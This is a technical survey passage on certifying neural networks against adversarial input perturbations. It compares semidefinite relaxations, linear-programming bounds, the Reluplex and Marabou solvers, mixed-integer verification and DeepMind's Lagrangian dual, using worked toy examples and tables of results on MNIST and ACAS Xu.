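The comparison covers only one network per method, one data set and one value of epsilon. When Raghunathan and colleagues repeated it on 1,000 test images for the second paper, some figures changed by up to four percentage points, but the pattern was the same. The linear-programming bound again failed on 97% of images for the semidefinite network, and the semidefinite bound failed on 93% for the other network.

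A certified error thus depends on both the network and the bound, so a high one may be poor evidence about the network itself. Someone who used only the linear-programming bound would conclude that the semidefinite network was worthless, yet it withstood PGD better than the network it was compared with.

The two kinds of training also differ in how much they help an exact solver. Tjeng and colleagues had reached a definite answer on every test image for a convolutional network trained on the linear-programming bound. The second Stanford paper reports that they could only bound the semidefinite network's error at 30%, while the paper's own relaxation lowered that bound to 20%. The exact solver, which was limited to 20 minutes per image, must therefore have run out of time on roughly a tenth of the images or more. The 75% of neurons that switch probably explain this too, since each may force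 the solver to branch.

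## Stanford's second semidefinite relaxation, for networks trained by other methods

The Stanford team's gradient-based certificate proved almost nothing about a network trained on a different bound. Later in 2018, the same three researchers presented another semidefinite program, which handles any number of layers and is not used in training. They tested it on networks trained without it, which they call foreign networks.

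Raghunathan and colleagues divide verification methods into convex relaxations, which can also be used in training, and exact methods from formal verification, which are meant to give tight answers on any network but are often very slow. They class their own method as a convex relaxation, though its goal of a tight bound on any network, however it was trained, is closer to the goal they attribute to formal verification.

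### Writing a ReLU as a quadratic equation

The relaxation starts from an exact reformulation. If ẑ is the input to a ReLU and z is its output, then z = ReLU(ẑ) holds exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z(z − ẑ) = 0.

The equation forces z to be either 0 or ẑ, and the two inequalities rule out the smaller value. A range l ≤ x ≤ u can also be written as a quadratic constraint, (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or equivalently x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. Verification then means maximizing a linear function subject to linear and quadratic constraints, which is equivalent to the original problem and just as hard.

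Now collect the number 1, the inputs and the outputs of all the hidden neurons in one long vector v, and let P = vvᵀ be the matrix of their pairwise products. Every constraint is linear in the entries of P. In the toy network, for instance, the equation z1² = z1(x1 + x2) becomes

P[z1, z1] = P[z1, x1] + P[z1, x2].

The only difficult condition left is that P must have rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. Raghunathan and colleagues replace it with the weaker requirement that P have no negative eigenvalues, which gives a semidefinite program whose maximum is an upper bound on the original maximum.

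Unlike the gradient-based certificate, the new one works for networks of any depth, because each equation links a neuron only to the layer before it and the constraints stay quadratic. An extra layer adds rows to P and constraints of the same form.

### The toy network: 2.41 instead of 3

As in the gradient-based program, the entries of P are dot products between vectors. The constant 1 becomes a unit vector e, and each input or neuron becomes a vector whose component along e is its value. In the real network all these vectors lie along e, but the relaxation also lets them point in other directions.

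The equation z·(z − ẑ) = 0 puts a right angle between z and z − ẑ, so z lies on the sphere that has ẑ as a diameter. This sphere has its centre at ẑ/2 and a radius of ‖ẑ‖/2. The largest value that the neuron can output is therefore

½(ẑ·e + ‖ẑ‖).

This is the ReLU of ẑ's value if ẑ lies along e, but the output can be too large if ẑ is longer than the magnitude of its value.

In the toy network, each input ranges over [−1, 1], so the vectors x1 and x2 have length at most 1. The hidden neurons receive ẑ1 = x1 + x2 and ẑ2 = x1 − x2, which add up to 2·x1. Adding the two largest outputs gives

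z1 + z2 ≤ ½(2·x1·e + ‖x1 + x2‖ + ‖x1 − x2‖).

The first term in the brackets is at most 2. Taken separately, each of the two lengths can also reach 2, and the bound would then be ½(2 + 2 + 2) = 3, exactly the linear program's answer. But they cannot both reach 2, because the parallelogram law requires that

‖x1 + x2‖² + ‖x1 − x2‖² = 2‖x1‖² + 2‖x2‖² ≤ 4.

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most 2√2. The bound is therefore ½(2 + 2√2) = 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

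The relaxed problem reaches this value when x1 equals e and x2 is a unit vector perpendicular to e. The input values are then 1 and 0, which is also where the linear program reaches its optimum. The linear program lets each neuron output 1.5 there, while the semidefinite program limits each to about 1.21 because it accounts for both neurons depending on the same two inputs.

The gradient-based bound was also 2.41, so the two semidefinite programs give the same bound for this network. Their bounds differ when both hidden neurons have a bias of −t. The same argument then gives a bound of 1 − t + √(1 + (1 − t)²) for t up to 1, and 1/t for larger t.

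| Upper bound on z1 + z2 | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second semidefinite program | 2.41 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Gradient-based semidefinite program | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Linear program | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

At t = 1 the new bound is exact. At t = 2.5 it is looser than the linear program's bound, because the linear program starts from the range of each neuron's input and so treats both neurons as permanently off. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that the triangle is the tighter relaxation for a single ReLU, and the last column shows that it can remain tighter for two. In this case, a verifier can easily fix the problem by removing neurons already shown to be off before it solves the semidefinite program.

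### Ranges for the hidden layers

In a deeper network, a vector that is too long in one layer loosens the relaxation in the next. Restricting a neuron to a range limits this, because the range, written as a quadratic constraint, caps the squared length of the neuron's vector. The input ranges are part of the verification problem, but ranges for hidden neurons are optional because the real network satisfies them anyway. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) separates constraints that define the verification problem from those that only strengthen its relaxation, such as cuts derived from these ranges.

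The function ReLU(ReLU(x)) shows the effect. The second ReLU changes nothing, and the function's value at x = 0 is 0. For x in [−1, 1], relaxing a single ReLU allows an output of up to 0.5 at x = 0, and relaxing both allows up to about 0.65. Adding the constraint that the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1 lowers this to about 0.60.

The effect was much larger in real networks. Raghunathan and colleagues computed the ranges with interval arithmetic, which was enough for good certificates. When they left out the ranges for hidden layers, more than 90% of the test images went uncertified. So the method still depends on bounds computed for one neuron at a time, even though its advantage comes from treating neurons jointly.

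### Random weights

Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two relaxations can grow with the size of the network. They take a network with d inputs and m hidden neurons, set each weight to +1 or −1 at random, and maximize the sum of the neurons' outputs with each input in [−1, 1].

The linear program is loose even at the centre of this cube. Each neuron's input is 0 there but ranges from −d to d over the whole cube, so the triangle allows an output of d/2. With m neurons, the linear program's bound is at least md/2.

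For the semidefinite program, let S be the sum of the squared lengths of the m output vectors. The ReLU equations make S equal to the sum of the dot products z_i·ẑ_i. This sum is at most ‖W‖·√S·√d, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the most by which it can stretch a vector, and √d comes from the d input vectors of length at most 1. It follows that √S is at most ‖W‖√d. The outputs add up to at most √m·√S, so the semidefinite bound is at most

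√(md)·‖W‖.

For random signs, ‖W‖ is very likely to be at most a constant times √m + √d. The bound is then at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m and d both equal n, the linear program gives a bound of at least n²/2 and the semidefinite program gives one of order n√n, so their ratio grows like √n.

The semidefinite bound on these networks is loose by at most a constant factor, however large the networks get. The true maximum is at least as large as the total from any choice of inputs. Setting the inputs to random signs gives a total of about 0.4·m√d on average, and setting each input to the sign of the sum of its weights gives at least about 0.8·d√m.

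None of this carries over directly to trained networks. The theorem covers one hidden layer without biases and assumes a cube positioned so that every neuron is unstable and has a range symmetric about zero. Training on the linear-programming bound moves a network away from these conditions by keeping neurons on or off, and the biased toy network shows that the linear program can then be tighter than the semidefinite relaxation. The theorem does suggest that we should expect the linear program to be loose when training has done nothing to tighten it.

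### Three networks trained by other methods

The main experiment compares the bounds on 1,000 MNIST test images at epsilon 0.1. Two of the networks come from the earlier comparison, one trained on the gradient-based semidefinite bound and the other on Wong and Kolter's bound. Raghunathan and colleagues trained the third, which has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, against PGD attacks with epsilon 0.3 and did not use a certificate in training.

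| Network trained on | Error under PGD | Uncertified, new semidefinite program | Uncertified, linear program | Uncertified, gradient-based bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based semidefinite bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| Linear-programming bound | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| PGD attacks | 9% | 18% | 100% | not applicable |

The new program did better than each older bound, even on the network trained for that bound. It improved on the linear program by only two percentage points on the network trained for the linear program, but there was little room for improvement, since no method can certify the 18% of images on which PGD fools that network.

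The linear program fails to certify 22% of inputs on the network trained with it, and 97% on the network trained with the gradient-based bound, where far more neurons switch on or off. The new semidefinite program fails to certify 20% on both networks.

The result on the PGD-trained network matters most, because that network's training did not target any certificate. The linear program could probably have done somewhat better than its 100%. Raghunathan and colleagues gave both programs the same hidden-layer ranges, computed with interval arithmetic, and Wong and Kolter's layer-by-layer method would have supplied narrower ones. A linear program depends heavily on these ranges because they set the height of its triangles.

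PGD can make this network misclassify half of the images that the new program failed to certify. Many of the others may be vulnerable to a stronger attack, because after PGD the correct class still led by an average of only 1.2 on uncertified images, compared with 4.5 on certified ones.

Solving the semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with five for the linear program. At 25 minutes each, 1,000 images take more than 17 days on one such machine. The general-purpose solvers that the team used could not handle convolutional networks of practical size. According to *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, these solvers' running time grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons and their memory use with the fourth, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the time by 64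 and the memory by 16. That paper replaces them with a first-order solver for the same relaxation.

An exact solver was competitive with the semidefinite program at this speed. In concurrent work, Tjeng and colleagues used one to prove that a convolutional MNIST network trained against PGD has an error of at most 7.2% at the same epsilon. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this figure, which is lower than theirs, to the convolutional design, but the solvers they had could not have run their own program on that network. On the network trained with the gradient-based bound, the semidefinite program did better than the exact solver.

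The same three people had built a bound that worked only on networks trained for it, and within a year they used much the same mathematics to remove that restriction. These experiments therefore count against the idea that a background in optimization leads to certificates tied to training. The three were still willing to accept an incomplete answer. Training on the new bound would have been impractical anyway, because it took 25 minutes per image.

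### When the relaxation is exact

In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studies when the bound stays exact without the rank-one condition. It does if the optimal matrix is unique and has rank one, because that matrix then corresponds to a real input.

Zhang studies a modified problem in which the attacker seeks the smallest Euclidean change to the input that brings the network's output within a distance ρ of a target. For a single ReLU with a target of 1, the relaxation is loose only if the original input x̂ is at most 0 and 1/(1 + |x̂|) ≤ ρ < 1. For a whole hidden layer, he proves that the relaxation is exact when ρ is small enough and the weights and target meet certain conditions. It is also exact when ρ is so large that the network's output on the original input is already close enough to the target.

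The relaxation is usually loose for networks with more layers, and ReLU(ReLU(x)) is again an example. Suppose the input is −1, the target is 1 and ρ is 0.4. The output has to reach 0.6, so the input must move to 0.6, a change of 1.6. The relaxation gives exactly 1.6 for a single ReLU, but only about 1.43 for the double ReLU, which computes the same function.

The difference lies in the set of vectors that the first ReLU may output. With one ReLU, its output vector must lie in a ball of radius ρ around the target, and the best choice lies along e. With two, it only has to be a vector from which the second ReLU can reach that ball. The second ReLU's output lies on the sphere with the first output z as its diameter, so the condition is

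‖ẑ_target·e − z/2‖ − ‖z/2‖ ≤ ρ,

where ẑ_target is the target value. The boundary of this region is a hyperbola, which bends so gently away from e that a vector can tilt without becoming much longer. Tilting brings the required input closer to the original one, so the relaxation prefers a tilted vector that no real input produces.

Zhang tested this on a convolutional MNIST network, using 1,000 images for each setting. He reports that the relaxation was exact in every case for the first layer alone and in no case for two or more layers.

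*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) calls the relaxation tight for a single hidden layer under mild assumptions, but that result is for Zhang's modified problem. The usual question, whether a wrong class can overtake the right one, is the limit of that problem as ρ grows to infinity and the target moves away with it. Zhang describes the relaxation as often loose in that limit. The toy network's bound is 2.41 instead of 2, even though it has only one hidden layer.

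The negative result about depth needs a similar qualification, because Zhang's program leaves out the hidden-layer ranges that made so much difference in the Stanford experiments. A certificate also doesn't have to be exact, as long as it shows that no wrong class can win. The Stanford program certified 82% of the images on a network with three hidden layers.

### Deeper networks and later repairs

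Depth also causes a numerical problem. The standard solvers follow a path through matrices whose eigenvalues are all strictly positive, so the constraints must allow at least one such matrix. A single neuron that is always off can rule this out, because its range forces a zero onto the diagonal of P. Removing all such neurons beforehand would require finding them, which is about as hard as the original problem.

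Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, measured how often this prevents a solver from solving the 2018 program. On MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, their solver succeeded on 98% of problems at eight layers, 14% at ten and none at twelve. They found signs of the same problem in wider networks from earlier verification research, whether or not those networks had been trained for robustness.

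Ueda and colleagues' most effective fix was to delete the ranges for the hidden layers. This let the solver succeed on every problem for twelve-layer networks and 66% for sixteen-layer networks, and it loosened the bounds only slightly. They conclude that researchers had copied these ranges from linear programming without good reason.

That result is hard to reconcile with the Stanford finding that more than 90% of images go uncertified without the ranges, but differences between the two tests may explain the conflict. The Stanford networks were much wider. The comparison by Ueda and colleagues includes only problems that every method could solve, which excludes nearly all the networks with ten or more layers, and it measures the values of the bounds, not the share of images certified. On current evidence, the ranges seem worth keeping in wide, shallow networks but may do more harm than good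 in narrow, deep ones.

Other researchers tried to reduce the relaxation's looseness. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) solves the program repeatedly, adding linear constraints after each round to exclude the false optimum just found. The gap to the true answer shrinks to zero as the number of rounds increases, but each round requires solving another semidefinite program, which is already the slowest part of the method.

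*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, including Zhang, 2025) instead builds the joint reasoning into a faster method. It uses semidefinite programming to derive a linear bound that links the neurons in a layer, then passes that bound through the network much as Fast-Lin does with its own linear bounds. The bound adds one parameter per layer and can be tighter than neuron-by-neuron bounds by a factor of up to √n, where n is the number of neurons it links. The method handled networks of up to 65,000 neurons, with bounds nearly as tight as those from full semidefinite programs.

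## Reluplex, the exact solver built at Stanford in the same years

Reluplex can prove that z1 + z2 never exceeds 2.2 in the toy network, where the true maximum is 2. The linear program can't, because its bound is 3, and neither can Stanford's two semidefinite programs, whose bounds are 2.41. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex as an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions.

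### Repairing first and splitting later

Reluplex searches for an input that violates the specification. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it rules out every case, it has proved that the specification holds.

The search extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex takes a set of linear equations and a lower and an upper bound for each variable. It starts from values that satisfy the equations but may fall outside the bounds, then moves one variable at a time back within its bounds, adjusting others so that the equations still hold. It stops when every variable is within its bounds, which gives a solution, or when some variable is out of bounds and no adjustment can bring it back, which proves that no solution exists.

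A ReLU is not a linear equation, so Katz and colleagues give each one two variables, its input ẑ and its output z, and allow them to violate z = max(0, ẑ) temporarily. Once all the variables are within their bounds, Reluplex picks a ReLU that violates this equation and changes one of its two variables to satisfy it. This may push other variables out of bounds, and the simplex steps then bring them back.

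Suppose the claim to check is that z1 + z2 is always below 1 in the toy network. Reluplex looks for an input where the sum is at least 1, starting with every variable at 0. It first sets z1 to 1, which raises the sum to 1. Since ẑ1 is still 0, it raises ẑ1 to 1 to match, then sets x1 to 1 to satisfy the equation ẑ1 = x1 + x2. This makes ẑ2 = x1 − x2 equal to 1, while z2 is still 0. Raising z2 to 1 repairs the last ReLU and brings the sum to 2. The input (1, 0) is therefore a counterexample, and Reluplex found it without treating "on" and "off" as separate cases.

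Repairs alone can't prove that the sum never exceeds 2.2, because there is no counterexample for them to reach. After five repairs to the same ReLU, Reluplex splits the problem into one case where the neuron is on and another where it is off. In the toy network, these splits produce the same on/off cases that gave the true maximum. None allows a sum above 2, which completes the proof.

In the worst case, the solver has to split every ReLU, and the number of cases doubles with each one. Reluplex often avoids this by tightening the variables' bounds, which can show that other ReLUs are always on or always off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. When a case leads to a contradiction, Reluplex identifies which split caused it and may undo several splits at once.

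The algorithm is sound and complete, but its implementation uses floating-point numbers because exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. The implementation checks the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 simplex steps and recomputes its equations if the error is too large. Katz and colleagues concede that this does not guarantee soundness.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

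Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a system in development that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which might not fit on certified aircraft hardware. Two of Reluplex's creators, Julian and Kochenderfer, had helped develop a neural network to replace the table. By 2017 the replacement was a set of 45 networks that together took up less than three megabytes.

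Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot test every point in a continuous range of inputs.

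Reluplex found a solution to each of eight simple test problems in 2 to 93 seconds. Four general-purpose SMT solvers each solved at most two within four hours. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, solved three in about a second each but ran out of time whenever it had to split cases.

The safety properties were much harder.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
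| Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs | 8 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proof | 5 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | not given |
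| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues say that retraining will address it. The 41 proofs in the first row took about 1.5 million splits.

These properties cover whole regions of possible encounters. Katz and colleagues also checked small cubes around five individual inputs, and the time this took depended heavily on the size of the cube. For one input, Reluplex needed six seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 altered the advice, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1. A larger cube usually leaves more neurons unstable, so Reluplex has more cases to consider.

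### Ten handwritten digits

Images are harder still, since an MNIST digit has 784 inputs instead of five. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to find the smallest change that turns a given digit into a chosen wrong class. Their network had three layers of 24 hidden neurons. They started each search from an adversarial example found by an ordinary attack, then repeatedly used Reluplex to check whether a smaller change existed, until they had located the minimum to within 0.001.

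Carlini and colleagues ran 90 searches on each network, one for each of nine wrong classes on each of ten images. For ℓ∞ changes, 38 searches finished on the ordinarily trained network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. When they measured a change by the sum of its absolute values instead, they had to add a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, and only 6 searches finished on the first network and 64 on the second.

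In the finished ℓ∞ searches, the attack's changes were on average about 12% larger than the smallest possible ones, though in many cases a change 30% or 40% smaller would have worked. In the 35 searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training increased the average smallest change from 0.039 to 0.165. So the training made this network harder for any attack to fool, not just known ones. But it made seven of the 35 cases easier to attack, and the cases that finished may not be typical.

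Carlini and colleagues could not explain why the adversarially trained network was easier to analyse. They suspected that fewer of its ReLUs switched on or off, but found no significant difference when they compared each image with its adversarial example. Comparing only two points could miss neurons that switch elsewhere in the region, which the solver also has to handle.

### Mixed-integer programming and the effect of a time limit

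Tjeng and colleagues verified much larger networks exactly. Their 0-or-1 variable for each unstable ReLU, here called a, enters the problem through four constraints:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − a).

If a is 0, these constraints force z to be 0, and if a is 1, they force z to equal ẑ. A mixed-integer solver first solves the triangle relaxation. If the resulting bound is inconclusive, the solver fixes one of the binary variables at 0 and then at 1, and bounds each case separately. In the toy network, the bound starts at 3 and falls to 2 after the same splits that Reluplex needs.

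Tight ranges for the neurons greatly reduce the solving time. Tjeng and colleagues compute the ranges first with interval arithmetic, then use slower linear programs only for neurons that still look unstable. On the small convolutional MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, the time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds when they computed the ranges over all possible images instead of the epsilon ball. It rose to more than an hour when they replaced each range's lower and upper ends, l and u, with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. Katz and colleagues had used a single very large constant in place of l and u when they tested Gurobi, which may explain much of its poor performance against Reluplex.

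Tjeng and colleagues report that they found smallest adversarial changes 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They took the Reluplex times from Weng and colleagues' paper, so differences in hardware may account for some of the speedup. They also verified a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, running out of time on only 0.31% of the images. The number of unstable ReLUs was a much better predictor of verification difficulty than the size of the network.

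| MNIST network, epsilon 0.1 | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (average) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained on the linear-programming bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 seconds |
| Large convolutional, trained on the linear-programming bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 seconds |
| Small convolutional, trained against PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 136 seconds |
| One hidden layer, trained on Stanford's gradient-based bound | 500 | 298 | 312 seconds |

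The last network is by far the smallest but took the longest. The solver could not rule out any wrong class in advance on this network, but it ruled out six or seven of the nine on the networks trained with the linear-programming bound.

On the same network, with a limit of 20 minutes per image, the exact solver found errors or adversarial examples for 14.36% of the test images, proved 69.19% robust and left 16.45% undecided. Its certified error was therefore 30.81%, higher than the 20% that Raghunathan and colleagues obtained on 1,000 test images with their second semidefinite program.

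A complete solver gives the exact answer only if it finishes. If it stops early, it has only linear-programming bounds for the cases still open, and these can be looser than a semidefinite bound. On the toy network, stopping before the first split would give a bound of 3, while the semidefinite program gives 2.41. The exact solver also ran out of time on 372 images that even Stanford's first certificate proved robust. Counting those images as robust would lower the solver's figure to about 27%.

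### The two Stanford groups

| | Reluplex | Semidefinite certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Research community | Formal verification | Machine learning |
| Question | Does any input in this region break the specification? | How far could a wrong class get ahead of the correct one? |
| Networks | Aircraft controllers with five inputs and 300 ReLUs | Digit classifiers with 784 inputs and 350 to 500 ReLUs |
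| Output | A proof or a counterexample, unless time runs out | An upper bound, which may or may not be low enough for a certificate |
| Use in training | None, though a counterexample can prompt retraining | The first bound was part of the training loss; the second only checked finished networks |

The contrast fits the idea that researchers' backgrounds shaped their methods, but the problems they faced may explain as much. Katz and colleagues were checking networks already trained for a safety-critical system, where engineers can act on a counterexample. The networks were also small enough for an exact search. Raghunathan and colleagues were studying defenses for image classifiers and could train a new network when that helped the proof. Tjeng and colleagues are a stronger exception to the idea, because their verifier is complete even though it uses mixed-integer programming, a method from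 optimization.

Researchers from the two lines of work had some direct contact. Carlini and colleagues told Raghunathan and colleagues that a version of the 72-neuron network misclassified six of the ten digits at epsilon 0.05, including four it got wrong without any attack. Raghunathan and colleagues considered their network, with a certified error of 35% at epsilon 0.1, substantially better. Ten images are very few for such a comparison, however. In their own paper, Carlini and colleagues welcome the certified defences presented at ICLR 2018 as an application of formal verification. They object that these defences work only on small networks and data sets, but admit that their own proofs have the same limitation. Tjeng and colleagues thank Raghunathan and Wong for sharing networks, and Katz and Carlini for discussing the results.

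### Marabou

Reluplex's successor, Marabou, began as a from-scratch rewrite of the same algorithm, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). Katz, now at the Hebrew University, and Barrett, still at Stanford, entered it with Haoze Wu in that year's verification competition. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes it as a complete verifier that uses a specialized convex optimization procedure and abstract interpretation. So the solver now relies on the kinds of methods that were once separate from Reluplex. Its benchmarks in the competition included ACAS Xu and the image-classification problems CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

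Researchers were still using Marabou in 2026. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats it as one of two state-of-the-art verifiers, alongside α-β-CROWN. Marabou runs on CPUs, while α-β-CROWN computes its bounds on GPUs. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) introduces a new way to choose which neuron to split and tests it in Marabou on MNIST networks with up to six layers of 256 neurons. The largest has about 21 times as many hidden neurons as the network Carlini and colleagues analysed in 2017.

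## DeepMind's Lagrangian dual and learned verifiers

Reluplex and the mixed-integer solvers rely on each ReLU having two linear cases, on and off. Some networks instead use smooth activation functions, which have no linear cases to split. The sigmoid, for example, rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, and tanh rises from −1 to 1 in the same way. In March 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind presented a bound that covers both smooth functions and ReLUs. They obtain it by applying weak duality directly to the exact problem, without first replacing each neuron with a triangle.

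### One multiplier for each neuron

In a network with one hidden layer, the hidden neurons receive ẑ = Wx + b, and the task is to maximize c·h(ẑ) over the allowed inputs x, where h is the activation function. The problem is hard because the equation ties every neuron to the same input. Dvijotham and colleagues attach a multiplier μ_j to each neuron's equation and then let ẑ vary independently of x, within known ranges from l to u. By weak duality, any choice of multipliers gives an upper bound:

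D(μ) = max { c·h(ẑ) + μ·(Wx + b − ẑ) : x allowed, l ≤ ẑ ≤ u }.

(The paper writes the multiplier term with the opposite sign.) Grouping the terms by variable splits the problem into small pieces:

D(μ) = μ·b + max over x of { (Wᵀμ)·x } + Σ_j max over ẑ_j of { c_j·h(ẑ_j) − μ_j·ẑ_j }.

The first maximum is easy to find because it is of a linear function over a cube, and each of the others is over a single variable. For a ReLU, the expression in brackets is linear on either side of zero, so its maximum is at l, 0 or u. Deeper networks need a second set of multipliers for the equations z = h(ẑ), but the problem still splits in the same way.

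In the toy network, each ẑ_j ranges from −2 to 2. If both neurons have the same multiplier μ ≥ 0, the input term is 2μ and each neuron contributes the largest of 2μ, 0 and 2 − 2μ.

| Multiplier for both neurons | Input term | Neuron terms | Upper bound on z1 + z2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 + 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 + 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 + 1.5 | 4.5 |

With multipliers of 0, nothing connects the neurons to the input, so the method gives the interval bound, 4. Multipliers of 1/2 give 3, the lowest bound the method can reach for the toy network.

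### Stopping at any time

D(μ) is convex because it is a maximum of functions linear in μ, and the multipliers are unconstrained. Dvijotham and colleagues minimize it with subgradient steps, which resemble gradient descent but also work where a function has corners. Each step finds the maximizing x and ẑ, measures how far they violate ẑ = Wx + b, and adjusts the multipliers in proportion to the violation.

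Suppose both toy multipliers start at 0 and the step size is 0.1. The best ẑ is then 2 for both neurons, and every input is equally good. If we pick the centre of the square, where Wx is 0, the violation is 2 for each neuron. Both multipliers rise to 0.2 and the bound falls to 3.6. Now the input (1, 0) is among the best choices and makes Wx equal to 1 for each neuron, so the violation is 1. The multipliers rise to 0.3 and the bound falls to 3.4. Two more steps bring it to 3. A fifth could overshoot to 0.6 and raise the bound back to 3.6, so one should shrink the steps over time and keep the best bound found so far.

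To prove that z1 + z2 never exceeds 3.5, we can stop after the second step. An ordinary linear-programming solver may not allow this. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* that most methods based on linear programs give a valid bound only once they have solved the program completely, and that those that can stop early take a long time over each step.

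The bound also depends on each neuron's range, from l to u. Dvijotham and colleagues first compute these ranges with interval arithmetic, and can then tighten a neuron's range by running the dual method with that neuron's value as the objective. They can stop these calculations early too, then rerun the main one with the tighter ranges.

### Sigmoid and tanh

A different activation function changes only the one-dimensional problems. For the sigmoid σ, the maximum of c_j·σ(ẑ_j) − μ_j·ẑ_j lies either at an end of the range or at a point where the slope is zero. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), so the second case requires

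σ(ẑ_j) = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4μ_j/c_j)),

which has a solution only if μ_j/c_j lies between 0 and 1/4. That leaves at most four points to compare. For tanh, the condition is tanh(ẑ_j) = ±√(1 − μ_j/c_j). The paper's formula for tanh lists the positive solution twice and omits the negative one. This is presumably a misprint, but anyone who copied it could miss the true maximum and get a bound that is too low to be sound.

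If no formula is available, one can split the range into short intervals and bound the two parts of the expression separately on each. Shorter intervals give a tighter bound.

The dual bound can be exact, as it is for the toy network with tanh in place of ReLU. The true maximum of tanh(x1 + x2) + tanh(x1 − x2) over the square is 2·tanh(1), or about 1.52, at the input (1, 0). Interval arithmetic gives 2·tanh(2), or about 1.93. With both multipliers at 0.42, the slope of tanh at 1, each neuron's term is largest at ẑ = 1. The input (1, 0) produces this same value at both neurons, so the violation is zero and the bound equals the true maximum.

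### The same optimum as the linear program

For ReLU networks, the bound can't be tighter than the one from the triangle relaxation. Theorem 2 of Dvijotham and colleagues' paper shows that minimizing D(μ) is equivalent to solving the dual of Ehlers's linear program.

Their proof simplifies the linear program's dual, but the result also has a geometric explanation. Each neuron term maximizes a linear function of ẑ_j and z_j over the graph of the ReLU. A linear function over a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner, and the three corners of the triangle relaxation, (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), all lie on the graph. Replacing the graph with the triangle therefore doesn't change the maximum. In the toy network with multipliers of 1/2, the corners at ẑ = −2 and ẑ = 2 both reach the maximum. Averaging them with weights 1/4 and 3/4 gives ẑ = 1 and z = 1.5, where the linear program reaches its optimum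 of 3.

For a smooth activation, the convex hull of its graph replaces the triangle. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) notes that this hull lies inside the region a relaxation gets by bounding the graph with one function below and another above.

Wong and Kolter's dual has the same optimum, but its multipliers must satisfy constraints, which their backward pass builds in. Dvijotham and colleagues object that building in the constraints makes the search for the best multipliers nonconvex. Their own search is convex but takes many steps. The backward pass takes one step, which is enough to find the multipliers of 1/2 for the toy network. The extra steps can be worthwhile because a search that starts from multipliers of 0 and keeps its best result never ends with a looser bound than interval arithmetic. Wong and Kolter's fixed choice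 of α can give a looser bound, as it did for the lower bound on z1 + z2.

Bunel and colleagues, from Oxford and DeepMind, later sped up the search. They keep each activation together with the linear layer that follows it, make two copies of each ẑ, and attach multipliers to the difference between the copies. The optimum stays the same, but there are fewer multipliers to adjust, and for the same μ the bound is at least as tight as DeepMind's earlier bound. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it was consistently tighter after the same computing time.

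Bunel and colleagues also used both duals inside an exact solver that splits ReLUs into cases. On their deepest network, with a limit of one hour per problem, the solver ran out of time on 9.6% of problems with DeepMind's dual, 7.2% with the first version of their new dual, and 54% with the commercial linear-programming software Gurobi. The duals ran on a graphics processor that handled 200 subproblems at once, while Gurobi ran on a single CPU. Bunel and colleagues regard this parallelism as a large part of the duals' advantage.

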